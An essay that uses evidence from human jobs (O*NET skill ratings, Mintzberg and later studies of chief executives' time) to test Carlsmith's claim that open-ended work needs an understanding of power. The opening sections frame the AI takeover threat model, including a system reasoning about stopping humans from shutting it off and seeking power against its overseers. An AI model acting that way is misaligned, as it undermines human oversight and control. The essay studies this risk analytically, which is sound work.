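# Do open-ended jobs require an understanding of power? Evidence from human occupations and what it implies for AI

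## The claim, and how human jobs could test it

An open-ended task has a broad goal, no fixed list of steps, and obstacles that nobody can list in advance. Examples include running a company, directing a research program and managing an election campaign. According to one argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a system able to do such work will have to understand power, meaning whatever helps an agent pursue many different goals, such as money, staff, authority, allies and information. This matters for safety because a system that understands power could also work out how to use it against the people in charge. Human occupations offer the nearest available test, because people have long done open-ended work, some following money and politics closely and others leaving both to somebody else.

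### Carlsmith's claim

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, develops the argument in detail. The systems that worried him have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or business strategy. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that those models are broad and well informed enough to represent, fairly accurately, the effects of gaining and keeping various kinds of power over people and the world around them.

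Carlsmith offers two questions as a rough test of strategic awareness. What would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware system can answer both about as well as humans can, and it uses the same models when it plans. A program that could write a fine essay on coups but never used that knowledge in its own plans would not qualify. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, doesn't qualify either, because it plans very well but its models cover only the Go board. Strategic awareness also comes in degrees, so it is often more useful to ask how much of it a system has, and about what, than whether it has any.

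Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness as a reason to build such a system. He ties strategic awareness to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents, and recognize the available routes to a goal. The tasks he has in mind include creating and selling profitable products, designing and running experiments, and achieving political goals. Executives, principal investigators (the scientists who head laboratories), and campaign managers do these tasks for a living.

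Carlsmith has two further reasons that human jobs cannot test. Training on large amounts of internet text is unlikely to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation, and awareness may develop in sophisticated systems whether or not their designers want it. So even if every occupation required no understanding of power, AI systems might still acquire one. But Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight, and writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems of this kind are not uniquely useful.

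Writers on AI risk have mostly reasoned about this point without testing it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a system better than the best humans at business, military and political strategy could model power accurately. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) interviewed six researchers who work on these risks, and several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of why they worried about AI systems that seek power. Evidence from occupations is better than an assumption, but it will not settle the matter, and Carlsmith himself warns against inferring what AI systems need from how humans work.

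### What there is to model

Modeling power means representing who controls what, how that could change, and what would follow if it did, and using this in planning. The phrase covers at least four things to model, and a person may understand one well and another poorly.

A director of a city's public libraries who wants to open a new branch most obviously needs to understand resources: how much money there is, who releases it and when, and what a larger sum would make possible. The director also needs to understand the politics of the organization, here the city government. Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008) point out in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power* that knowing who the most powerful people are is of limited use. To anticipate support and resistance, the director also needs to know whether the powerful tend to act together, which constituencies they represent,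 and whom each of them influences. Rivals, unlike a budget, respond to the director's moves. If the parks department wants the same plot of land, the director has to consider what its head will do once the library plan becomes public.

The last object is the director's own leverage, which is whatever the director can give, withhold or threaten that changes what others do. For example, the director could promise a council member a reading room in the right district, or let people know that a budget cut would close a popular branch. This object is the closest of the four to the worry about AI, because an agent that models its own leverage has begun to treat itself as one of the powers in the situation.

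Models of power also differ in scope. A local model covers the budgets, decision makers and rivals that bear on one job. The director has a local model if they know that the council votes on the budget in June and that its finance chair usually follows the treasurer's advice. A general model extends beyond the job to the agent's own position and the consequences of resisting those in charge. The director has a general model if they can work out what would happen after refusing an order to close a branch, including who could dismiss them, who would object, and how savings or friends in the press would help in that conflict and in most others.

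Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry that Carlsmith cites for a closely related concept, describes the general model in a machine. The system understands that it is an AI running on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers who have beliefs and goals, and that the wider world is relevant to its objectives. A system that understands this could easily notice that it can no longer act if somebody shuts it down.

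Carlsmith's two test questions fall roughly on either side of the line between local and general models. The question about more computing power resembles one that any manager answers when setting a budget, and a local model may be enough for it. The question about being turned off resembles one about being dismissed, and needs a general model. An occupation could therefore strongly support the view that open-ended work requires a local model, but give very little support to the view that it requires full strategic awareness. It matters a lot whether a local model tends to develop into strategic awareness.

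### Understanding power, seeking it and wanting it

An agent can understand power accurately without seeking it. In a later essay, part of a series on how to make advanced AI safe, Carlsmith treats the ability to recognize routes to power as only one of several conditions for seeking it dangerously. The agent must also care about outcomes far enough in the future for power to be useful, and its options must give it an overall incentive to seek power. He believes existing AI agents meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but he is much less sure about the incentives.

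He gives the example of an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has about an even chance of getting $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. She may understand the payment system and the police perfectly well and still decide against it because she likes her job, dislikes lying, or fears getting caught. Her model of power would be the same if she decided to try.

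Modeling power also differs from being good at office politics. Organizational psychologists define political skill as the ability to understand others at work and to use that understanding to influence them. Modeling power overlaps with the understanding but doesn't include the influence. Some people can accurately tell who has power in a meeting but persuade no one there, while others use charm to get a larger budget with only a vague idea of who approved it.

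Finally, wanting power may have little to do with either. *A legend in one's own mind* (Alzahawi, Reit and Flynn, 2024) compared 472 executives' self-reported desire for promotion, status and senior positions with ratings of the same executives on ten leadership competencies. More ambitious executives rated themselves as more effective, but their managers, peers and subordinates, taken together, did not. The estimated effect of ambition was 0.13 in the self-ratings and 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the others' ratings. Subordinates alone rated ambitious leaders slightly higher, but the evidence for that was weak. Only 37% of the executives approached took part, and all of them already held management jobs, so the result may not apply to people in lower positions. Still, it is a reason not to treat a leader's desire for power as a sign of what the work requires.

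### Three hypotheses

Occupations could support Carlsmith's claim strongly, weakly, or in a form that he might not welcome. Three hypotheses mark out the possibilities.

The necessity hypothesis holds that nobody can do open-ended work without modeling power. Dul, who works on a method for identifying necessary conditions in data, explains that if a necessary condition is absent, the outcome is certain to be absent too, and no other strength can compensate. One well-documented exception would therefore refute the hypothesis: a person who did open-ended work to a high standard with no usable picture of the money, the politics or the rivals, and with nobody else supplying one.

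A correlation between modeling power and success is poor evidence for or against necessity. It can be strong even if a few people succeed without modeling power. It can also be weak when modeling power is necessary, because people may need only a minimum level of it. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *NCA FAQs*, a guide to the same method, defines a necessary condition as one that must be present, possibly at a certain level. If every chief executive in a sample is above that level, the differences among them may not predict success, even though a chief executive below it would fail.

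The advantage hypothesis is instead that people can manage without modeling power but do the work better with it. Averages are the right evidence for testing this. It would count against the hypothesis if people with a more accurate picture of power got no better results than others in the same kind of job. Results here are the product of the job, such as profits, findings or votes, and exclude pay and promotion for reasons explained below.

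A positive finding would also need careful interpretation, because abilities are correlated. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) analyzed 2,603 assessments of candidates for top management jobs, each covering 30 characteristics. The first pattern they found was that candidates who rated well on one characteristic tended to rate well on the others. An executive who understands a company's politics well probably understands its accounts well too, so a researcher who measures only political understanding will credit it with the effects of both.

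The division-of-labor hypothesis holds that an organization doing open-ended work needs someone who understands power, but that not everyone has to. A specialist can leave resources and politics to an intermediary, such as a patron, a manager or a colleague. Two observations would count against this. If an organization did open-ended work well for years while nobody in or around it kept track of money, politics or rivals, that would show the hypothesis is too strong. If specialists with capable intermediaries repeatedly failed because they themselves did not understand the forces around them, that would show that more people need to understand power than the hypothesis allows.

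The division-of-labor hypothesis can be true of some jobs and the necessity hypothesis of others. A chief executive, for example, may have to model power so that the engineers don't have to. A brilliant mathematician with no interest in budgets therefore can't count against the necessity hypothesis until someone has checked who secured the funding for the mathematician's work.

### Winning a post and doing its work

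Evidence from human jobs can mislead because researchers who study people in powerful posts are studying only those who managed to get them, and a skill that helps someone get a post may not help them do the work. If most chief executives turn out to be shrewd about power, the reason may be that running a company takes shrewdness, or that shrewd people beat their colleagues to the job.

Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence, which is becoming influential in a group, from leadership effectiveness, which is performing well in the leader's role. In *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups*, Härtel, Hoch and Back (2024) had 364 people, most of them students, take turns leading short tasks in online groups and then rate one another on both. Extraversion mattered more for emergence, since group members valued people who came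 across as assertive. Agreeableness and emotional stability mattered more for effectiveness. Brief exercises, mostly among students, are very different from running a company, and both outcomes were the opinions of fellow participants. But the same gap appears in real firms.

Company boards seem to choose chief executives on the wrong evidence. Among the candidates Kaplan and Sorensen studied, those with greater general ability and stronger interpersonal skills were more likely to get the job. Their earlier research had found that success in the job was associated with general ability and with execution skills, such as speed, aggressiveness and holding people to account. They conclude that boards give interpersonal skills too much weight. "Interpersonal" here means treating people with respect, listening, accepting criticism and working in a team, so the finding is not direct evidence about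 political skill. Firms also promote salespeople on the wrong evidence. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) found that outstanding salespeople were more likely to become managers, and that sales among their new subordinates then tended to decline. Firms were overlooking characteristics that better predicted who would manage well, although the researchers allow that the prospect of promotion may motivate salespeople enough to make up for the worse management.

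None of these studies measured anyone's understanding of power. But they make it unsafe to infer what a job requires from the traits of people who succeed in it, and Carlsmith's claim is about what the job requires. A company can give an AI system a role without the system having to outmaneuver anyone for it. Studies of promotion, salary and reputation are therefore weak evidence here, and studies of what people do in the job and what results they get are stronger.

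Winning a post is not always separate from doing the job, because many people have to keep winning the post they already have. A principal investigator whose grants run out has no laboratory, and a chief executive who loses the board's confidence soon has no company to run. Keeping the grants or the board's confidence is part of these jobs as organizations now arrange them, even if someone else could in principle take over that task. A campaign manager's job is to win a post for another person, so skill at winning elections is skill at the job itself, while skill at getting hired by candidates is not.

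## Official job ratings: a chief executive compared with three other occupations

Researchers who want to know what a job requires, rather than what helps people get it, can start with job analysis, which systematically describes a job's tasks and the skills and knowledge they need. The US Department of Labor publishes these descriptions for most kinds of work in the American economy. Its Occupational Information Network (O*NET) database lists 1,016 occupations and has data on 923 of them. Analysts rate every occupation on the same list of skills, so readers can compare chief executives with people whose work is also difficult but involves less money or less bargaining.

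### Where the task lists and ratings come from

According to *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2023), people who hold a job, or experts on the occupation, rate its tasks, its activities and the knowledge it needs, while trained analysts rate the skills. Job holders know best what they do all day, but analysts are more likely to understand abstract terms such as "systems evaluation". Job holders also rated the skills until 2008, and many of them found the questions confusing.

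Some job holders may also inflate their ratings to influence decisions about matters such as pay and training, as the organizational psychologists Morgeson and Campion and their colleagues suggested in research cited by Burgoyne and Reeder. Skill ratings may be easier to inflate than task ratings because they are harder to check. A colleague can see whether an executive presented a budget, but not how much negotiating skill it took.

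Chief executives regularly deal with people who control money and authority. O*NET's *How do they match* page lists tasks such as directing the organization's budget, preparing budgets for approval, and presenting to legislative and other government committees about policies, programs or budgets. Executives also preside over or serve on boards of directors and appoint department heads, according to the database's *Occupation keyword search*. They negotiate or approve contracts with suppliers, distributors and government agencies.

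Doing these tasks well seems to require a local model of power. For example, an executive who prepares a budget for approval needs some idea of who will approve it and what they will accept. But none of these tasks obviously requires a general model. By the official definition, chief executives work within guidelines set by a board or similar body, and no listed task involves working out what would happen if they defied that body.

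For the skill ratings, eight analysts give each of 35 skills two scores for each occupation. Importance runs from 1 to 5, where 3 means "important" and 4 means "very important". Level runs from 0 to 7 and describes how advanced the skill has to be, with 0 meaning that the job doesn't need it. The database publishes the averages. For example, chief executives score 1.00 for the importance of installing equipment and 0.00 for its level.

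Each level scale comes with examples, which analysts receive as part of their rating materials (Crawford, Reeder and colleagues, 2021, *O\*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates*). On the database's *Negotiation* page, the examples are giving a manager reasons for changing a work schedule (about level 2), agreeing with a wholesaler to sell goods at a set cost (about level 4), and negotiating a treaty as an ambassador (about level 6).

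### Four occupations side by side

Analysts rated 90 occupations in Cycle 24, the 24th round of ratings, published in 2023. The table below compares chief executives with three of the others. Emergency management directors plan for disasters and coordinate the response, so their work is unpredictable. Labor relations specialists bargain over disputes and agreements between employers and unions. Financial quantitative analysts build mathematical models for banks and investment firms, which is technically hard work. Each cell gives the average importance and then the average level from O*NET.

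| Skill | Chief executive | Emergency management director | Labor relations specialist | Financial quantitative analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 4.13 / 4.75 | 3.38 / 3.50 | 4.13 / 4.38 | 2.88 / 2.88 |
| Managing financial resources | 4.25 / 5.25 | 2.63 / 2.75 | 2.00 / 1.63 | 2.88 / 3.00 |
| Social perceptiveness | 4.13 / 4.25 | 4.00 / 4.13 | 3.75 / 4.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| Persuasion | 4.00 / 4.75 | 3.63 / 4.00 | 3.88 / 4.38 | 3.13 / 3.38 |
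| Complex problem solving | 4.38 / 4.88 | 4.13 / 5.38 | 3.63 / 3.75 | 3.88 / 4.13 |

A job that requires one skill tied to power may not require another as much. Negotiation is rated as important for the labor relations specialist as for the chief executive, but managing money is rated 2.00 for the specialist and 4.25 for the chief executive. Specialists may need to know what a union would strike over, but they rarely decide how the employer spends its money. Training and development managers, whom analysts rated in the database's next cycle, show the opposite pattern, with 3.63 for managing money and 3.00 for negotiation.

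A general impression of seniority could distort this comparison, because analysts may feel that a chief executive should be good at nearly everything. Averaged over all 35 skills, chief executives have the highest importance score of the 90 occupations in the Cycle 24 summary, at 3.19. One way to correct for this is to compare each score with the occupation's own average. Negotiation is then 0.94 above average for the executive and 1.50 above average for the labor relations specialist. Managing money is 1.06 above average for the executive and 0.63 below average for the specialist. The separation remains after this correction, and negotiation is more distinctive of the specialist's job than of the executive's.

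The occupations differ much less in social perceptiveness. The executive, the emergency director and the labor relations specialist all score between 3.75 and 4.13, and only the quantitative analyst scores clearly lower. Understanding other people's reactions seems to matter in any job that depends on their cooperation, whether or not it comes with much money or authority.

### Does harder work need more of the skills tied to power?

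The emergency director appears to need a higher level of complex problem solving (5.38) than the chief executive (4.88), despite scoring much lower on negotiation and finance. Few occupations average more than 5.5 on any skill, so 5.38 is close to the top of the scale in practice. The half-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so disagreement among the eight analysts probably doesn't explain it. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that hard and unpredictable work doesn't have to rate high on every skill tied to power.

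The emergency director's higher level rating for *Complex Problem Solving* may reflect the wording of the scale. O*NET's example of a high level, about 6 out of 7, is planning emergency relief for a large metropolitan area. That almost describes the emergency director's job, and an analyst who reads it just before rating the occupation may well choose a high number. The importance scale has no such examples, and there the executive leads by 4.38 to 4.13. Importance and level are usually very closely correlated across the database, so this unusual reversal strengthens the suspicion that the example affected the level rating.

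The executive's rating for finance may benefit in the same way. CareerOneStop's *Skills Matcher*, a self-assessment tool sponsored by the same department, uses overseeing the yearly budgets of a large firm as an example of a high level of financial management. Chief executives also have higher levels than emergency directors in other skills that bear on difficult decisions, with 5.38 against 4.25 for judgment and decision making and 5.13 against 4.13 for systems analysis. The ratings therefore do not show that the emergency director's work is harder overall.

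Comparing financial quantitative analysts with general and operations managers avoids that problem, but gives more modest support to the same idea. The analysts score at least as high on complex problem solving, with an importance of 3.88 against 3.63 and a level of 4.13 against 3.88. They score lower on negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness, and slightly lower on managing money. This shows more clearly than the emergency director's ratings that a difficult job can require less of the skills tied to power. But a difficult problem may have a precise goal and a known method of checking the answer, in which case it isn't open-ended. The emergency director is therefore the better example of open-ended work.

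Neither occupation refutes the necessity hypothesis, that nobody can do open-ended work without modeling power. The emergency director's 3.38 for negotiation falls between "important" and "very important", and the 2.63 for managing money is well above the bottom of the scale. If open-ended work requires only a minimum understanding of money and politics, an emergency director could easily have it and still score far below a chief executive.

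### Principal investigators and campaign managers

The ratings are much less useful for the other two jobs that Carlsmith's examples suggest, principal investigator and campaign manager. Neither appears as an occupation among the 90 in Cycle 24 or in the Cycle 26 list.

The closest official category for heads of laboratories is probably natural sciences manager. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Natural Sciences Managers* page, these managers set goals for researchers, budget for staff and equipment, hire and evaluate scientists, and communicate project proposals and findings to clients and management. Some continue their own research, while others spend most of their time directing other people's. The category therefore mixes scientists who run a laboratory with managers in industry and government, and a professor who heads a university laboratory may count as a postsecondary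 teacher instead. The Bureau doesn't list competing with other laboratories for grants, the part of a principal investigator's work that bears most directly on power.

Campaign managers fit even less well. Fundraising managers, whom analysts rated in Cycle 26, do one part of a campaign manager's job, but they don't have to decide where to spend the money against an opponent who is making the same decision. Ratings for either category would be a poor substitute for evidence about the people who do the work.

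### What the skill list leaves out

None of the 35 skills concerns rivals, coalitions or a worker's own leverage. The National Research Council points out in *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) that all uses of the database rely on the features it includes. For studying power, three of the four things to model are missing or nearly missing, and the fourth, resources, is only partly covered.

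The definitions are narrower than the names suggest. Negotiation means "bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences", which a patient mediator could do without asking what either side might withhold. Managing financial resources means deciding how to spend money and accounting for it, but not finding out who controls the money or how to get more. Persuasion is about influence rather than understanding. The database's *Persuasion* page gives the example of changing a jury's opinion in a complex legal case. Social perceptiveness comes closest to an understanding of power because it includes understanding why people react as they do, but a library director could correctly read everyone's reactions at a council meeting and still not know that the finance chair usually follows the treasurer's advice.

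These omissions weaken the evidence from the emergency director in particular. The job has a level of 5.00 for coordination, slightly above the executive's 4.88. A director who has to get hospitals, utilities and fire services to act together may need a detailed picture of who can release vehicles, who can close a road, and which agencies refuse to work with one another. That would be modeling power in the full sense, but the analysts rate no skill that covers it. Scores for negotiation and finance, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence of whether a job requires such a picture.

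According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the Department of Labor has since divided these skills into "essential" and "transferable" ones, and a future release of the database will expand the description of working conditions from 57 elements to 81. The announced additions include remote work, workload and electronic monitoring of performance, none of which concerns allies or rivals.

### Agreement among analysts and accuracy

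Burgoyne and Reeder estimate how consistently eight analysts rank occupations by the importance of a skill, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The figures are 0.92 for negotiation, 0.91 for managing financial resources and 0.90 for complex problem solving, all above their target of 0.80. A single analyst would be much less reliable, at between 0.53 and 0.59 for the same skills. With eight ratings averaged, gaps as large as the one between 4.25 and 2.00 are not due to the choice of analysts.

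But the eight opinions are not fully independent. Most occupations have been rated before, and Fleisher and Tsacoumis (2012), in *O*NET Analyst Occupational Skills Ratings*, changed the procedure so that analysts could consider the previous ratings. Some of the agreement may therefore come from analysts seeing the same earlier ratings. Agreement was slightly lower in Cycle 23, and Burgoyne and Reeder think a likely reason is that 32 of the 80 occupations were new and had no earlier averages to consult.

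The eight analysts also work from the same written information about each job, without visiting a workplace. If that information makes an occupation sound more political than it is, all eight may make the same error. In a 1997 review of possible inaccuracy in job analysis, Morgeson and Campion considered social causes, such as pressure to conform, and cognitive causes, such as too much information to take in. Using trained analysts instead of job holders addresses the motive to inflate a rating, but not the pressure to conform or the excess of information.

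Even perfectly accurate ratings would describe only a typical job. The chief executive category covers both companies and public organizations, and the published average does not show which executives follow every line of the budget and which leave it to a finance director. This matters for both the division-of-labor hypothesis and the necessity hypothesis, because an average hides exceptions.

The ratings also don't show whether people with a skill get better results. Analysts judge negotiation very important to chief executives, but the rating procedure doesn't test whether better negotiators run more profitable companies. Researchers have used differences between types of job to predict where political skill will matter, but they then have to measure how actual workers perform. Someone also has to record an executive's day to find out how much of it goes to boards, budgets and rivals.

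## Chief executives: what they spend their time tracking

In the late 1960s, Henry Mintzberg, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent a week with each of five chief executives and recorded what they did. They ran large American organizations: a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a technology corporation and a manufacturer of consumer goods. Later researchers have followed far more executives, some of them for months. Their records show that chief executives spend most of their working time with other people, including many who control money or authority. The records reveal less about what the executives were keeping track of during that time.

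### Five executives for a week each

Managers' descriptions of their work don't help much. Mintzberg writes in *The Manager's Job* that most managers, when asked, will say they plan, organize, coordinate and control, but that anyone who watches them may be unable to match what they do to those words. Other researchers had asked managers to fill in diaries on printed forms, but a form can list only the activities its designer expects. A diary might show that a manager met a supplier in the boardroom for 53 minutes, but not why they met or what they discussed.

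Mintzberg's *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970) describes his alternative, in which a researcher follows a worker and codes each activity as it happens. Mintzberg kept one record of when activities began and how long they lasted, another of all the mail, and a third of every conversation, including who took part, who started it and its purpose. He worded each purpose on the spot, then reduced the number of categories and recoded everything after the fieldwork. If he missed a meeting or heard only one end of a telephone call, the executive summarized it for him in a sentence or two.

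The five executives worked 202 hours between them. Scheduled meetings took up 59% of that time, desk work 22%, unscheduled meetings 10%, telephone calls 6% and walks around the building 3%. About half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes. Mintzberg also divided their conversation time by purpose. They spent 40% of it giving, receiving or reviewing information and 21% making decisions, including 8% negotiating. Requests accounted for 18%. Most of the rest went to ceremonies, scheduling and the boards of outside organizations.

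### The roles that involve power

Mintzberg derived ten roles from these purposes and sorted them into three groups in *Managerial Work* (1971). The interpersonal roles are figurehead, leader and liaison. The informational roles are monitor, disseminator and spokesperson, and the decisional roles are entrepreneur, disturbance handler, resource allocator and negotiator. Liaison, monitor, resource allocator, disturbance handler and negotiator have the most to do with power. Mintzberg's account of his coding method describes a morning in which "Mr. M.", a composite executive, does most of these things.

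As a liaison, an executive keeps up contacts outside the organization, for example by meeting others in the trade at conferences. These contacts supply information and sometimes favors, so they are a form of power.

As a monitor, the executive collects news about the organization and its surroundings, much of it by word of mouth. At 8:40 Mr. M.'s assistant warns him of trouble at a coming meeting because some people think the company forced out a man called Mike. They talk it over, and at 8:55 Mr. M. telephones the chairman of the board to pass on the warning. In about 20 minutes, Mr. M. has modeled power on a small scale by learning who is angry and what they might do, and deciding who needs to know first.

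A resource allocator decides who gets money, staff and the executive's own attention. The head of the Antwerp office writes to Mr. M. to complain that the treasurer won't release funds for an anniversary celebration. Mr. M. hears the treasurer's side and writes back that he cannot interfere. He probably could, but overruling the treasurer might have done him more harm than disappointing the Antwerp office. Later he telephones the controller to say that the medical department doesn't need a new wing because it isn't using the space it has.

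Disturbance handlers deal with unplanned problems. According to the OpenStax textbook chapter *What are the roles that managers play in organizations?*, some crises arise because bad managers let a situation deteriorate, but good managers just as often face crises they could not have anticipated. Handling these crises is part of what makes the job open-ended. Not every disturbance involves power, though. For example, Mr. M.'s day begins with news of a factory fire, which mainly calls for repairs.

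The negotiator's role depends most on leverage. A vice-president reports that the other side in a deal is asking for 13 million. Mr. M. tells him to say that the company won't go above 10, but privately raises his real limit from 11 to 12. Stating a lower limit than his real one makes sense only if he has some idea of how the other side will react.

Two later studies found top managers doing much the same work. In *Mintzberg was Right!* (1983), researchers observed four top managers for a week each, conducted unstructured interviews, and found support for the original study in all important dimensions. In *A Day in the Life of a Chief Executive* (1997), McCann observed six heads of New Zealand government agencies. The heads spent over 65% of the day in meetings and some of their time "fire-fighting" with other agencies or the media. McCann found that Mintzberg's ten roles still applied, but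 added an eleventh, risk manager.

Together, these studies cover only 15 executives, but their agreement across decades and countries suggests that Mintzberg's five were not unusual. This agreement is weaker evidence for his list of roles, because an observer who already has ten roles in mind will probably find most of them. In *Rounding out the Manager's Job*, Mintzberg recalls becoming discouraged with such lists, including his own.

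A 1982 study by John Kotter looked at 15 general managers, who work below the level of chief executive. They built agendas, meaning loosely connected goals and plans for their areas of responsibility, and networks of people who could help carry out those agendas. McCann quotes Kotter's description of agenda-setting as a largely informal process that uses "many subtle methods". The networks are better evidence for Carlsmith's claim than hours spent in meetings, because to build one, a manager needs some idea of whose cooperation a plan depends on, and those people may be outside the manager's authority.

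### Three percent of meeting time with customers

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School collected a much longer record from 27 chief executives of large companies. Bloomberg Opinion's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings* (2018) reports that the executives' assistants coded their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks. All 27 had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so they were not a random sample.

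The chief executives spent 72% of their working time in meetings, averaging 37 a week. *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* (Moore, 2018) reports that they spent 43% of their time on the agenda they had set for themselves, 36% reacting to events inside and outside the company, and 11% on routine duties such as board meetings and earnings calls. Reviews of departments and business units took roughly 25% of their working time, according to Bain & Company's *Building a Next-Level Business Performance Review*. These categories overlap, since a review may also advance the executive's agenda.

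Bloomberg Opinion compared the two sets of executives. The shares of time for Mintzberg's five cover conversation, including telephone calls, while those for the 27 cover only meetings.

| | Mintzberg's five executives | Porter and Nohria's 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 40.4 | 62.5 |
| Contacts or meetings the executive initiated | 32% | 51% |
| Time with subordinates | 48% | 70% |
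| Time with customers | 3% | 3% |
| Time with suppliers | 17% (including associates) | 1% |

In the later study, customers and suppliers together got 4% of executives' meeting time, even though customers provide a company's income and suppliers can hold up its production. Executives spent far more time with people who already had to answer to them. This suggests that executives do not follow every source of power closely.

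One explanation is that no single customer matters much to a very large company. Another is that the heads of sales and purchasing follow customers and suppliers, then report to the chief executive, who spent 55% of meeting time with senior managers. If the second explanation is right, even chief executives leave part of understanding power to others, as the division-of-labor hypothesis would predict. They still need to know which of those managers to believe, and that depends partly on the managers' own interests.

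Meetings with subordinates have other purposes. According to Associations Now's *CEOs Time Strapped Not Always Time Savvy* (2018), Porter and Nohria write that chief executives must spend time with each constituency to provide direction, create alignment, win support and gather information. Winning support clearly involves power. But providing direction may involve little more than explaining a decision, and an executive can gather information about a product without learning anything about who controls what.

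The amount of time a chief executive spends on a relationship also doesn't measure how much it matters. Board meetings are only part of the 11% that went to routine duties, yet the board can dismiss the chief executive. An executive might need only one short conversation to learn that the directors have lost patience.

### Leaders, managers and company performance

Neither Mintzberg nor Porter and Nohria studied enough executives to test whether any way of spending time is associated with better results. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Interviewers telephoned each executive or a personal assistant every day for a week, in the morning to ask about the day's plans and in the evening to ask what had happened. For each activity, they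 recorded details such as its type, its length, how many people took part and which functions those people worked in, such as finance or production.

The executives spent 70% of their time interacting with others, mostly inside the firm. They spent 4% on emergencies, while Porter and Nohria's executives spent 36% reacting to events. The two figures may describe similar weeks, because an event can call for a reaction without being an emergency.

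With thousands of different combinations of activities, the researchers needed a simpler description. They used an algorithm that looks for activities that tend to occur together in the same executives' diaries, and had it find two patterns. Each pattern is a list of probabilities, one for every kind of activity. An executive's behavior index, θ, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the weight of the second pattern. The probability that the executive does activity *a* in a given block of time is then

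(1 − θ) × (probability of *a* in pattern 0) + θ × (probability of *a* in pattern 1).

Executives close to pattern 0, whom the researchers call "managers", make more plant visits, spend more time with production staff and suppliers, and hold more one-on-one meetings. Executives close to pattern 1, called "leaders", spend more time with other top executives and hold more meetings that combine several functions or bring insiders and outsiders together. The average index was 0.36, so a typical executive mixed the two patterns but was closer to a manager.

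Firms with leaders performed better. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 7% higher sales, after accounting for the firm's employees and capital, and with about $3,100 more profit per employee. A firm's performance before it appointed an executive did not predict that executive's index, and productivity at firms that hired leaders rose gradually over about three years afterward. The executives' behavior therefore seems to reflect more than successful firms hiring leaders or giving them more time for large meetings.

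Bandiera and colleagues' model fits the data best if some firms need chief executives who behave like leaders and others need ones who behave like managers, with about 17% of firms ending up with the wrong type. Most firms run by managers were as productive as those run by leaders. The researchers could not separate an executive's behavior from unmeasured traits such as charisma.

This is only indirect evidence for the advantage hypothesis, which holds that modeling power improves the work. An executive might meet with the heads of finance, production and marketing to see who sides with whom, or to agree on a delivery date. Leaders were more common in large firms and in industries with complex work, and Bandiera and colleagues interpret the pattern mainly as coordination. An executive could coordinate well simply because everyone in the room wants the same thing and lacks the same information.

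### Contact with powerful people is not a model of power

A time record shows how long a chief executive spent with the board, but not what the executive tried to understand about the directors. Two executives might each record four hours with their directors. One might have worked out beforehand which directors would oppose an acquisition, whom those directors listen to, and what would change their minds, while the other presented the accounts and answered questions.

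Mintzberg's records come closest to showing the difference, because he coded purposes and talked with the executives at the end of the day about their strategies and aspirations. But his coding rules hide much of the politics, because he usually recorded a conversation's ostensible purpose and ignored what he called double-talk unless it was obvious. In his example, a manager who asks a colleague's opinion of Martin for a job may be seeking advice, or may want Martin to hear through the grapevine that he is under consideration. Someone else may show the boss a plan so that, if it fails, they can say the boss had a chance to stop it. Mintzberg might have coded the first conversation as a request and the second as giving information.

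The negotiation category is also narrow, covering only bargaining between organizations. Time a chief executive spent bargaining with a department head over next year's staff would be counted under another heading. The 8% of conversation time recorded as negotiation is therefore a poor measure of how often executives had to consider what others wanted and could withhold.

Larger studies miss even more. Bandiera and colleagues recorded only activities that lasted longer than 15 minutes, while about half of the activities in Mintzberg's study took less than nine minutes. Mr. M.'s five-minute call to the chairman, which Mintzberg's contact record lists as "informing", would not appear in the larger study.

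The observations do support the more limited conclusion that chief executives regularly face situations in which a local model of power is useful. The composite Mr. M. has one, covering the chairman, the treasurer and the people upset about Mike. Nothing in his morning requires a general model. Some real executives surely have one, but a record of their meetings is unlikely to show it.

### How accurate is "reasonable accuracy"?

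Strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, requires modeling power "with reasonable accuracy". Executives run companies despite their errors, so those errors give some idea of how much accuracy the job requires. They seem to manage even when their knowledge of at least some facts about their organizations is surprisingly inaccurate.

*Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* (Mezias and Starbuck, 2003) reports that few researchers had checked managers' perceptions against the facts, and that those who had often found large errors. Starbuck's lecture notes, *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, give results for managers enrolled in an executive business degree. About 35% were very accurate, with errors below 11%. Another 35% grossly underestimated, with errors between −75% and −100%, and 24% grossly overestimated, with errors from 200% to 4,800%. Job experience did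 not reduce the errors. At a very large firm, between 40% and 80% answered "I don't know."

Research methods may produce some of these errors, as Starbuck and Mezias (1996) had already warned in *Opening Pandora's Box*. A manager can know that sales are falling without being able to give the correct figure. Das (2003) objects that research measuring the extent of managers' errors misses what is relevant to managing. An executive might also be very bad at estimating numbers but excellent at predicting who will support a merger, since colleagues' reactions provide constant feedback about who supports whom.

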